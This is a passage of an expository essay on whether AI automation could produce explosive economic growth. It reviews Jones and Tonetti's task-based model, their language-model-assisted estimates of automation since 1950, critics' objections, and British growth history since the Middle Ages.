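Here B is the output from one unit of capital. If the economy invests a share i of its output, and a share d of its machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at a rate of i · B − d. In Jones and Tonetti's model, investment is 20% of output, depreciation is 5% a year and capital is initially worth 2.5 years of output, so B is 0.4. At those values, a fully automated economy would grow at 3% a year. If machines became twice as productive, it would grow at 11%, and if their productivity doubled again, at 27%. Better machines raise the level of output in an economy that still needs people, but they raise the growth rate in a fully automated one, so continuing progress there makes growth accelerate without limit.

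Full automation of research has a stronger effect. Machines produce ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output is used to build more machines that do research. In Aghion and colleagues' equations, income becomes infinite at a finite date. Income in a real economy can't become infinite, so the result means growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy or materials, limited it.

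Jones and Tonetti compare three possibilities for the long run:

- People always have to do some essential tasks, say 5% of them. Unlimited machines doing the other 95% raise output about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 if nobody changes jobs. In the long run, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.
- Machines take over everything by some date, and growth becomes explosive.
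- The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth may or may not become explosive, depending on the other assumptions.

These possibilities can look alike for a long time. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of AI as a continuation of past automation, the growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. A long period of steady growth is therefore weak evidence about whether any tasks will prove impossible to automate.

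Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Jones's essay as a reason to expect only modest effects in the medium term. That conclusion also requires an assumption about how long the weak links will last, which can't be derived from the model. Besiroglu argues that investors will concentrate on automating whatever holds back growth, because that work becomes the most valuable. When the last of it is automated, the productivity built up in other tasks could produce a sudden spurt of growth.

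Which tasks are essential also matters. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still be caring for confused dementia patients at night, running kindergarten classes and rewiring old buildings for decades. Bayesian Investor replies in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that some of these tasks may resist automation, but not the ones needed for industrial expansion. On this view, later weak links would mostly be things like energy, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would stop mattering. The objection is serious because the model simply assumes that every task is essential to all output. A country can build chip factories without more kindergarten teachers, at least for a while. But its GDP also includes childcare and nursing, and cost disease would increase their share of spending as chips got cheaper.

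In some models, growth can become explosive without full automation. Aghion and colleagues find that, with an elasticity of exactly one, this can happen once machines do a large enough share of the tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### New tasks as a rival explanation

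The models so far have a fixed list of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain the stability of the past century by arguing that as machines took over old tasks, new technology also created tasks that people did better than machines. In making shirts, for example, machines took over spinning and weaving, while computerized design and new kinds of market research gave people more to do. Automation reduces labour's share of income (the displacement effect), and new tasks raise it again (the reinstatement effect). If the two effects keep pace, machines do a constant share of current tasks but a rising share of the tasks of 1800. Growth then stays steady because the economy gets no closer to full automation. They report that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. They also find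 that reinstatement was considerably weaker, and displacement stronger, in the three decades before 2019 than in the decades before that.

Jones and Tonetti leave out new tasks because these fit badly with weak links. If every task is essential, a new one is another possible bottleneck and could easily reduce output. Both accounts can produce steady growth and a stable labour share, so it is hard to tell from the past which is right, but they have different implications for AI. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, people would still have work after AI took over all of today's tasks, provided that they were better than AI at the new tasks that appeared. They would lose that advantage if AI could learn new tasks as quickly as they can.

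### How well economists know the elasticity

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, the unautomated tasks that limit total output. Economists regard them as a serious constraint. How serious a constraint they are depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured directly. Researchers have usually estimated the elasticity between capital and labour instead.

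Jones and Tonetti cite a mean elasticity of 0.3 from a review of many studies by Gechert and colleagues, and more recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. For an economy with 90% of its tasks automated, the ends of that range imply maximum gains of about 66-fold and 49 million-fold. Moderate uncertainty about the elasticity produces such different results because the elasticity determines the exponent in the formula for the gain. The second figure is absurd as a forecast, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that assuming unlimited machines exaggerates the gains when tasks substitute for each other easily.

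Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks that are already automated and also automate new ones. Estimates for capital and labour include both responses, while the elasticity between tasks covers only the first. This is a good reason to prefer the lower figures, and even 0.3 could be too high. Bayesian Investor gives the value in Jones's work as 0.2, which would reduce the maximum gain at 90% automation from 27-fold to 18-fold.

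Computers provide a test of the elasticity over much larger changes than most studies cover. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti. If the elasticity were above one, the share should have risen as computing became cheap. People also found many new uses for computers, which would have raised the share, so the fall is fairly strong evidence that the elasticity is below one. It doesn't show how far below, because nobody knows how much the share would have fallen without the new uses.

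A more basic difficulty is that the formula keeps the elasticity constant however far the economy moves from past experience. Economists have estimated it from periods when the amounts of capital and labour changed moderately, then applied it to machines that do thousands of times as much work as people. Clancy warns that simplifications that are harmless in ordinary conditions may not be in such extreme ones, and Erdil and Besiroglu give the same reason for not being highly confident in their own conclusions.

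The error could make the estimated gain too small or too large. Essential tasks can turn out to be avoidable once there is enough reason to avoid them. Some farmers gave up ploughing when herbicides could control the weeds, and shoe factories stopped tracing each customer's feet. If businesses could similarly redesign their work to avoid the remaining human tasks, these weak links would limit output less than the estimates suggest. On the other hand, people can have enough of a product, as they eventually did with cotton cloth. More of it then adds very little, and the true gain would be smaller than a constant elasticity implies.

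## Estimates of how much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate that by 2023 machines had taken over about 72% of the tasks that people in American private business still did in 1950. American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year throughout. Their estimates give the share of remaining tasks that passes to machines each year, which the theory leaves open. Jones and Tonetti use that share to work out how much growth the country would have lost without automation.

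Jones and Tonetti have revised their paper several times. The estimates below come from the version of 29 March 2026, which warns that "the numbers may change". The newest version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), came out on 23 November as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

### How a language model measured automation

Most of the data are standard. Output, capital, hours and income come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for private business (1950–2023) and from the Department of Agriculture for farming (1950–2021). Official industry accounts cover computers and electronics, motor vehicles, retail, and publishing (which includes software) for 1987–2017.

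No agency records which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each sector, but this would have been a huge job and would have required detailed rules to keep the assistants' judgements consistent. They instead used OpenAI's Deep Research, in which a language model looks up sources and writes a report. For each sector, the model listed essential tasks. Then, for dates roughly ten years apart, it marked each task as automated, not automated, or automated to some percentage. The automated share is the unweighted average across tasks.

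| Private business | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital's share of income | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

People still did 67% of the tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023. Machines had therefore taken over 48 of the 67 percentage points, or 72%. The average rate over the 73 years is

x = ln(0.67 / 0.19) / 73 ≈ 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year

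The rate of automation was fairly steady, at about 1.6% before 1975, 1.9% from then until 2000, and 1.7% since. Half of the tasks that people did in 1950 had been automated by about 1990. The estimated rate was 1.6% in retail, 2.0% in farming, 2.4% in motor vehicles, 3.2% in software and 4.2% in computers.

The second row of the table shows how much the measured extent of automation depends on how tasks are weighted. In the task model, capital's share of income equals the share of spending that goes to tasks done by machines. Machines went from doing a third of tasks to four-fifths, but their share of current spending rose only from 35% to 42% because the tasks they took over became cheap.

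### What the task list leaves out

The published instructions cover only motor vehicles. They specify 100 tasks that people could in principle do, all of which must have been part of making cars both in 1950 and today. This keeps the list fixed, as the model requires, but it excludes tasks that have disappeared since 1950 and new ones, such as programming a welding robot.

New tasks are probably the larger omission. In the Department of Labor's 1890s survey, only 4% of the hand tasks had disappeared, while a third of the factory tasks were new. People do much of the new work, so a list without it makes the present economy look more automated than it is. Leaving out new tasks is correct, however, when the question is what happened to the work of 1950.

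The instructions may also tilt the list towards automated work, because they include a warning not to neglect tasks that machines have fully taken over, with painting the outside of the car as an example. Counting all tasks equally adds another uncertainty, since the result depends on how finely the language model divides the work. If it splits welding into five tasks and leaves management as one, welding counts five times as much. Jones and Tonetti justify equal weights by pointing out that their model already includes each task's importance in its productivity terms, but the result still depends on where the language model divides one task from the next.

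The instructions define an automated task as one done "without human involvement", but the language model probably also counted many tasks that still had an operator. For farming, the automated share was under half in 1950, and a rate of 2.0% a year since then would bring it to roughly 85% by 2021. Judging by the crop records, about 40% of the farm work of 1800 is automated under the strict definition, and 75% to 95% if machines with drivers count. The two lists have different base years, so the comparison is inexact.

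The series also cannot run back to 1800. At 1.7% a year, the automated share would have been zero in about 1926, long after the reaper, the power loom and the steam-powered shoe factory came into use. Either automation was much slower before 1950, or a list that has to fit the economy from 1950 onward leaves out much of the work that machines had already taken over.

### Why the switch itself adds nothing

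Suppose a task costs $100 by hand, and a machine that could do it for $150 gradually gets cheaper. The firm switches when the machine's cost reaches $100, so at first it saves nothing. If the machine keeps improving by 3.6% a year while the cost by hand stays at $100, the task costs about $49 twenty years later, and the whole saving comes from improvements after the switch.

Jones and Tonetti prove that, in their model, when machines improve smoothly, switching a task from people to machines does not in itself add to total factor productivity (TFP) growth, the part of output growth that more capital and labour do not explain. Automation still raises growth because it moves work from people to machines, which improve faster.

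The result would not hold for a machine that was much cheaper than a person when it arrived. An AI model that could do a task for a hundredth of the wage on the day of its release would bring a large gain at once. Jones and Tonetti note that such a jump would add to the measured effect, but they assume in their accounting that jumps are unimportant.

The share of growth that came from automation therefore depends on how much of a machine's later improvement counts as automation. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new companies. The answer is very little if a company like Apple counts as new only in its first year, but nearly all of it if every company founded since 1900 counts as new.

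### Separating better machines from better workers

The main equation splits TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at the tasks they do, plus everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Neither is directly observable, so Jones and Tonetti calculate an upper limit for the baseline:

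baseline ≤ growth of A − x / (1 − σ)

A is labour productivity adjusted for labour's share of income, and it grew by 2.3% a year in private business. It rises when people get better at their tasks, but also when automation concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks. Subtracting x / (1 − σ) removes the second effect. With an automation rate of 1.7% and an elasticity of 0.3, this term is about 2.4%, which leaves a baseline of at most −0.1% a year. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, so the gap must have been at least 3.6 percentage points.

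A baseline near zero means that people have barely improved at individual tasks since 1950, unless something else was pulling productivity down. This is more plausible given that the official TFP figures already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti argue that a graduate today would probably be only slightly better at writing an essay without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

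The calculation also explains why a conventional analysis that doesn't track tasks finds that capital in private business became 1.0% less productive each year. In the task model, this can happen even while every machine improves, because automation spreads the available machines over more and more tasks.

The upper limit assumes that the tasks firms automate at any time use, on average, at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. People evolved over millions of years to walk and see, but not to multiply. If people are slow at the tasks that suit machines, those tasks will use a lot of labour.

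That assumption is plausible for arithmetic and for threshing with a flail. It is less clear for work that firms automate because it is simple and repetitive, whether or not it takes much time. Jones and Tonetti present no direct evidence for the assumption and call for later research to test it. If the automated tasks had used only half as much labour as the average task, the correction to A would be half as large, which would affect the estimates in the same way as halving the automation rate.

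### Freezing automation in 1950

To measure how much growth depended on automation, Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines could not take over any more tasks after 1950. Machines keep improving at the historical rate, but only at the tasks they already did. Because of cost disease, those tasks take a shrinking share of spending, so the improvement matters less each year. In this scenario, capital's share of income falls from about a third to almost nothing by 2023. The actual share that year was 42%.

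| | Freeze year | TFP growth per year | Minimum loss per year | Minimum share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 1.0 points | 87% |
| Farming | 1950 | 3.3% | 0.9 points | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 1.0 points | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 1.7% | 0.8 points | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8% | 0.9 points | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8% | 2.5 points | 20% |

TFP in private business rose about 2.4-fold between 1950 and 2023. If automation had been frozen over that period, TFP would have risen by only about 12%.

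The 87% is not directly comparable with the figures for single industries, where the freeze begins in 1987. An earlier freeze gives the loss more years to build up. A freeze in 2020 would have caused almost no loss by 2023, even if automation mattered as much as ever. The freeze year is a kind of base year, and a statement that "automation caused 87% of growth" means little without it. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts the contribution at "around half" of past growth.

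The starting year doesn't explain all of the differences. The freeze in farming also begins in 1950, but farming loses only 28% of its TFP growth. Capital's share of farm income is high, and machines improved more slowly relative to people than in any other sector on the list. The baseline was also higher, at up to 1.5% a year. That fits the crop records, which show better seed and more fertiliser raising yields without automating any task.

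The experiment is an accounting exercise, not a prediction of what a ban on automation would have done. If engineers had known that machines could never take over new tasks, many would have worked on better hand tools or on improving existing machines. Jones and Tonetti accept that research would probably have shifted, but they hold it fixed for simplicity. The true loss could therefore have been smaller than the calculation implies.

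Even so, the result changes how the history since 1950 bears on AI. On these estimates, automation was the main reason productivity grew at all, and it had to continue for growth to stay at 2%, so steady growth during large-scale automation doesn't show that automation added little.

### How much depends on the automation rate

Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculation with other elasticities and with an automation rate only half as high as the language model's answers imply.

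| Private business | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | Half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible baseline | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Smallest possible gap, in points | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Minimum share of TFP growth lost | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not given |

The conclusion holds fairly well across elasticities. Even at an elasticity of 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated more than half of TFP growth. At 0.5, the loss exceeds 100% of that growth, so productivity would have fallen.

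That conclusion does not hold if the automation rate is half as high. The baseline could then be 1.1% a year, nearly all of TFP growth, and machines need not have improved noticeably faster than people. Jones and Tonetti give no freeze result for this case. With a gap of only 0.1 points and a capital share of at most 42%, the minimum loss would be about 0.04 points a year, or less than 4% of TFP growth. Because these are lower limits, automation could still have mattered much more, but this method would no longer show that it did.

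An error of that size is possible. The language model had to estimate, for instance, what percentage of a task machines did in 1957, and it may have counted machines with operators as automation throughout. A constant bias would have little effect on the rate, which depends on how the human share changes over time. But if people still did 80% of the tasks in 1950 and 40% in 2023, the rate would be about 0.95% a year, little more than half the estimate. Jones and Tonetti gave a blunter warning in the January version than in the March one, calling their reliance on ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to calculate margins of error, which the March version still lacks.

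### Other measures of automation

In 2024, the economists Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu published a series for the automated share. According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones and Liu inferred both the automated share and the productivity of machines from industry data, rather than asking anyone to list tasks. To do so, they assumed that nothing else raised productivity. For manufacturing, they found that the average productivity of machines at the tasks they did had hardly grown since 1960.

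The estimates disagree about how automation works. If machines hardly improved, most of the growth must have come from giving them more tasks. Jones and Tonetti find almost the reverse. In their estimates, switching tasks from people to machines adds nothing, and machines in car making improved at least 5.5 percentage points a year faster than people after 1987. Part of the difference may come from what the two averages measure. Machines can improve at every task they do while their average stays flat, if each newly automated task starts at a low level and pulls down the average.

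Each method depends on an assumption that nobody has checked. Jones and Liu avoid relying on a language model's judgements, but any gain from better management or better products appears in their series as automation or better machines. Jones and Tonetti allow for such gains, but need an outside measure of automation to isolate them. In 2024, Julieta Caunedo and Elisa Keller took a third approach, using the falling price of equipment to measure how much machines had improved. They concluded that better equipment was the main reason workers left farming and explained about a third of the shift into services.

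*What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found a similar rate. Over the past fifty years, robots each year became able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. This only loosely supports Jones and Tonetti's estimate, because the study measures what robots can do, often only in limited settings, while Jones and Tonetti study what machines actually do. The two can differ widely. Anthropic estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States but compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks.

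### Two projections

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, which improves machines and so raises output again, although new ideas get harder to find. They assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure they chose by judgement.

The model is run with two speeds of machine improvement. One continues the pattern of private business since 1950, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.

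| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | About 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Later | 2.5% by 2075 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

If past patterns continue, growth barely changes within a working lifetime. Income per person in 2060 would be 13% higher than with constant growth. The paper's introduction gives the 2.5% growth rate, while its chart of the same simulation seems to show growth reaching that rate by about 2060 and 2.9% by about 2080. Neither date would make much difference to a forecast for the next few decades.

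The other projection is less a forecast than a test of what very fast automation would do. The simulated economy is already growing at 4.2% a year at the start, and at 6.1% by 2030. Growth in 2040 is still below both common thresholds for explosive growth, 20% and 30% a year, but it would have to pass them before income became infinite.

The strength of the feedback between output and research decides where growth ends up. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number, Φ, which they approximate as

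Φ ≈ (human improvement + x / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

If Φ is above one, growth explodes. Below one, and as long as the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth per person settles at

long-run growth = population growth × Φ / (1 − Φ)

The computer projection has a Φ of about 2. The full model gives a Φ of 0.95 for private business. With population growing by 1% a year, growth would then eventually reach 19% a year, though the economy would take far more than a century to get close. A continuation of past trends could therefore eventually produce unusually fast growth, even though the change would be slow at first.

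This long-run figure is extremely sensitive because Φ is close to one. Halving the automation rate while keeping the other inputs fixed would reduce Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3% a year. Given the same uncertainty about the language model's answers, future growth could therefore be near-explosive or slower than in the past.

### How the results moved between versions

In January, Jones and Tonetti put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more and found that a freeze in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. By March, these figures had fallen to 3.6 points and 87%. Jones's slides from February and May show that the projections changed too.

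| | Extra income in 2060 if past patterns continue | Extra income in 2080 | Growth in 2040 if the economy is like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February 2026 | 19% | 55% | No such projection |
| March 2026 | 13% | 35% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 | 15% | 38% | 13.0% |

The projection based on past patterns has been fairly stable, since none of these changes would be easy to see in ordinary statistics before mid-century. The faster projection rose by more than three percentage points in about a month.

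The elasticity seems to have changed as well. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports two figures from a recent working paper by Jones and Tonetti. Output rises by less than 1% if tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times as productive, but falls by 68% if they become a tenth as productive. If no one changes jobs, the standard task formula gives this 68% fall at an elasticity of 0.2, but only a 39% fall at 0.3. The newer calculations therefore probably use 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor attributed to Jones in July. On the March data, an elasticity of 0.2 would put the minimum loss from a freeze between 57% and 87%.

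Jones began a leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to work as a paid employee of Anthropic, according to the author's note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The March estimates predate the move.

### What critics say about the projections

Most critics accept the accounting of the past but object to using it as a guide to AI. Coey, writing on 11 March about the January version, calls the accounting a very reasonable way to measure past automation but sees nothing in the model specific to AI; a growth economist ten years ago would have recognised all of its parts.

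One of Coey's objections is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task by the same proportion. In practice, companies would aim their research at whatever was holding back output. The March version doesn't change this. Rising wages encourage firms in the model to automate more tasks, but researchers still cannot choose to work on the tasks that limit output. This omission probably makes the projected growth too slow, though by how much depends on whether more research would lead to progress on the remaining tasks.

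Coey also argues that recent progress in AI may have changed quantities that the model treats as fixed, such as how hard new ideas are to find. Bayesian Investor points out that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The March version partly addresses this objection with its computer projection, which drops the assumption that machines improve at their historical speed. But that projection still takes its speed from a different part of the historical record, and it keeps the old relationship between research and ideas.

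The model also doesn't treat AI that improves AI separately. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that feed into each other. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Both papers include tasks that hold back the rest, so the difference from Jones and Tonetti's forty years shows how much the timing depends on the structure of the model.

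Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", AI labour that grows with investment in AI. The model already lets capital replace people completely at any task where it is cheap enough, so a digital worker would be a very capable machine. The difference would come from letting it take over many kinds of tasks at once. Another suggestion is to let people and machines work on a task together, as many people now do with AI. The model doesn't allow this, so AI that made nurses or electricians faster at their own work would not ease those bottlenecks in the model.

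Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because robots able to do most human work might arrive around 2030. He attributes the slow growth in the projections almost entirely to the low elasticity, not the automation rate. The formula for Φ doesn't support that for long-run growth, because halving the automation rate lowers Φ more than cutting the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.1 does. The disagreement about robots is more important, because a rate estimated from 1950–2023 would be irrelevant if machines could do every task by 2030.

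Other economists think even the computer projection is too fast. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, which is about twice the historical rate and well above what Jones and Tonetti project from past patterns.

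## Whether growth sped up when the work of 1800 was mechanized

Output per person grew by less than 0.2% a year in medieval and early modern England, and has grown by about 2% a year in the United States for more than a century. This roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate took well over a hundred years and never brought a leading economy near 20% a year. Mechanization therefore came with faster growth, but not explosive growth.

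### Growth in output per person since the Middle Ages

Historians reconstruct early output from manorial accounts, farmers' probate inventories, and tax and customs records. For housing and domestic service they simply assume growth in line with population. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, reports these rates:

| Period | Growth in output per person, % a year |
|---|---|
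| England, 1270s–1700 | 0.18 |
| Britain, 1700–1750s | 0.19 |
| Britain, 1750s–1800s | 0.44 |
| Britain, 1800s–1850s | 0.74 |
| United Kingdom, 1870–1913 | 0.8 |
| United Kingdom, 1950–1973 | 2.4 |
| United Kingdom, 1973–1995 | 1.7 |
| United Kingdom, 1995–2007 | 2.4 |
| United Kingdom, 2007–2018 | 0.3 |

Before 1800, output per person sometimes grew faster than the long averages. It grew by 0.76% a year in the half-century after the Black Death and by 0.82% a year between the 1650s and 1700, slightly faster than in the early nineteenth century. But population was falling in both periods, which left more land and equipment for each person. After 1800, output per person rose while population was growing by 1.34% a year.

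Two other estimates for the Industrial Revolution agree closely. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, finds that output per worker rose 64% between 1770 and 1860, or about 0.55% a year. Clark (2002), in *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution*, gives 0.54% a year for output per person between 1760 and 1861. Most of the increase in Crafts's estimate came after 1830. Growth was 0.43% a year before 1800, 0.31% from 1800 to 1830 and 0.92% from 1830 to 1860.

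Economic historians used to think the acceleration was much sharper. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole put growth in output per worker at 1.3% a year for 1800–30, four times the current estimate. Slower growth after 1760 implies that Britain was already richer in 1760 than historians had thought, so the revision moved some of the growth to an earlier period.

Economic historians still disagree about when growth sped up. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) describes a gradual acceleration, while *The Industrial Revolution* (Clark, 2024) describes a change from almost no growth in efficiency before 1800 to modern rates by 1860. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses wages and population to date the start of productivity growth to 1600. If technology doesn't change, wages fall as population grows and rise when plague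 reduces it. England in 1630 had almost the same combination of wages and population as in 1300, but after that both began to rise together. The paper estimates no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

Growth sped up however these disputes are settled. Bare subsistence cost about $400 a year in 1990 prices, and British output per person was around $3,000 by the mid-nineteenth century. Even if the average person in 1270 had lived at subsistence, growth over the next 580 years would have averaged only about 0.35% a year. Actual growth was slower, since Broadberry puts medieval output per person at about $800.

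For the United States, 2% is a rounded figure. Broadberry gives 1.5% to 2.0% as the normal range for rich countries. American output per worker rose from 90% of the British level in about 1870 to 128% in 2007, growing about 0.26 percentage points a year faster than Britain's. British output per person grew by about 1.4% a year over that period, so American growth was probably between 1.6% and 2%. This estimate is approximate because it combines output per worker with output per person.

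The Maddison Project, a database of historical incomes, is the standard source for such comparisons. Its 2020 version changed the American series considerably to fit a comparison with Britain in 1913, and Broadberry prefers the 2013 version for that reason. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, examine how the choice of benchmark year biases estimates of past incomes. Like automated shares, these estimates depend partly on which year's prices are used.

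### Flat since 1900, but much faster than before 1800

Growth hardly changed after the early twentieth century as automation continued. Machines in the United States probably did about a fifth of the work of 1800 by 1910 and half of it by around 1950. Growth stayed near 2% throughout, apart from wars and slumps.

Growth rose several-fold compared with the centuries before 1800. The size of the rise depends on the baseline. A growth rate of 2% is about eleven times the English rate for 1270–1700, but only four and a half times the British rate for 1750–1800.

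Rapid population growth makes the early acceleration look smaller than it was. According to Crafts, the population Britain had gained by 1820 would have lowered real wages by about 25% under earlier conditions. Wages instead rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820, which left them almost 50% higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages predicted, a difference equivalent to about 0.8% a year.

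In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu uses the long comparison to argue that accelerations of the size he expects from AI are "something of a historical norm". Clancy accepts that growth has sped up before, but replies that economists don't usually attribute those accelerations to a sudden increase in the economy's supply of intelligence.

The change since 1800 would count as transformative, though not explosive, by the test of a roughly tenfold rise in growth. But the acceleration was slow. In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, an AI takeoff counts as fast if one doubling takes at most a quarter as long as the doubling before it. No doubling of world output since 1100 has met that standard. The closest, which ended in 1870, took 83 years, or 37% as long as the one before. These figures include population growth, so they overstate the rise in output per person.

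Automation could explain both the earlier rise in growth and the steady growth of the twentieth century. Automating a constant share of the remaining tasks each year can produce steady growth. If that share rose from almost nothing before the Industrial Revolution to 1% or 2% a year and then stayed there, growth would rise and then level off, roughly as it did. This explanation works only if mechanization caused much of the rise.

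### Why cotton did not transform national growth

Mechanization began in industries that were too small to raise national growth very much. An industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its speed:

national productivity growth = Σ (industry's output / GDP) × industry's productivity growth

Clark applies this formula to 1780–1860, using the economist Deirdre McCloskey's estimates of productivity in each industry.

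| Industry | Productivity growth, % a year | Output relative to GDP | Contribution, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.6 | 7% | 0.18 |
| Wool and worsted | 0.9 to 1.8 | 7% | 0.10 |
| Iron and steel | 0.9 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Canals and railways | 1.3 | 7% | 0.09 |
| Shipping | 2.3 | 6% | 0.14 |
| Farming | 0.45 | 27% | 0.12 |
| Everything else | About zero | 85% | −0.06 |
| Whole economy | | | 0.58 |

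The shares add up to more than 100% because industries also sell to each other. Productivity in cotton rose nearly eightfold in eighty years, but this added only 0.18 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. National productivity grew 0.58% a year, or about 59% over the period. Without cotton's contribution, it would have grown about 37%.

Cotton contributed nearly a third of the total, which is still large for a single industry. Crafts's lower estimates of national productivity growth would raise that share to about two-fifths. The 7% is an average over eighty years, and cotton was much smaller at the start. This helps explain why productivity grew slowly in the late eighteenth century, when inventors produced the famous spinning machines.

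Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of British workers. Cotton mills and their machinery made up less than 2% of the national capital stock in 1860. The economic historian C. Knick Harley considers the contribution of textiles, iron and engineering modest. The labour needed to weave a yard of cloth could therefore fall by over 95% while the national economy grew slowly.

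Foreign customers also received part of the gain. As British manufactures became cheaper, the price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840, so Britain had to export about 80% more goods to pay for the same imports.

### Machines, coal, trade, knowledge and institutions

Textiles and iron, where factory machinery mattered most, account for about 0.30 of the 0.58 points of productivity growth in Clark's table, so roughly half is a reasonable upper estimate for the contribution of factory mechanization before 1860. Some of that half came from other changes, such as the division of labour, which mattered a good deal in the American factories of the 1890s. But machines outside the factory, such as steam locomotives and threshing machines, also added some growth.

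Steam power added little to growth at first. Crafts estimates that it contributed 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker in 1760–1800 and 0.02 in 1800–30. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points in 1830–50 and peaked at 0.41 in 1850–70, about a century after James Watt's patent. Early low-pressure engines burned so much coal that they were often not worth installing, and in 1830 Britain's steam engines together provided only about 165,000 horsepower.

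In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2004) nevertheless attributes the entire acceleration in labour productivity to technological change, including the effect of new equipment. The two findings are consistent because technology includes much more than steam engines. Better ships, canals and farming methods also raised productivity, and many of these improvements did not move a task from a person to a machine.

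Coal and trade were partly causes of mechanization, so they are not simply rival explanations for growth. The historian Robert Allen argues that Britain's unusual combination of high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable there first. London's growth encouraged the coal trade, while overseas trade kept up the demand for labour.

Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, gives more weight to knowledge. He argues that scientists and inventors shared a method of experiment and could draw on many skilled craftsmen. This helps explain why improvements continued for decades after the first inventions. Broadberry considers the two accounts compatible because Allen explains which machines were worth inventing, while Mokyr explains why so many people could invent them.

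The case for institutions is harder to test. Some economists credit the political settlement of 1688 with making property more secure, but the main inventions came almost a century later. If Bouscasse and colleagues are right, productivity growth had begun almost a century before the settlement. Patents seem to have been a weak incentive. Clark points out that James Hargreaves, Samuel Crompton and Edmund Cartwright, who invented major textile machines, gained nothing from patent protection.

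In Broadberry's view, Britain became rich mainly because its economy shrank less often and less severely than others. He suggests that institutions that gave more people economic opportunities may have made it more resilient. Mechanization would not directly explain why the economy shrank less often or less severely.

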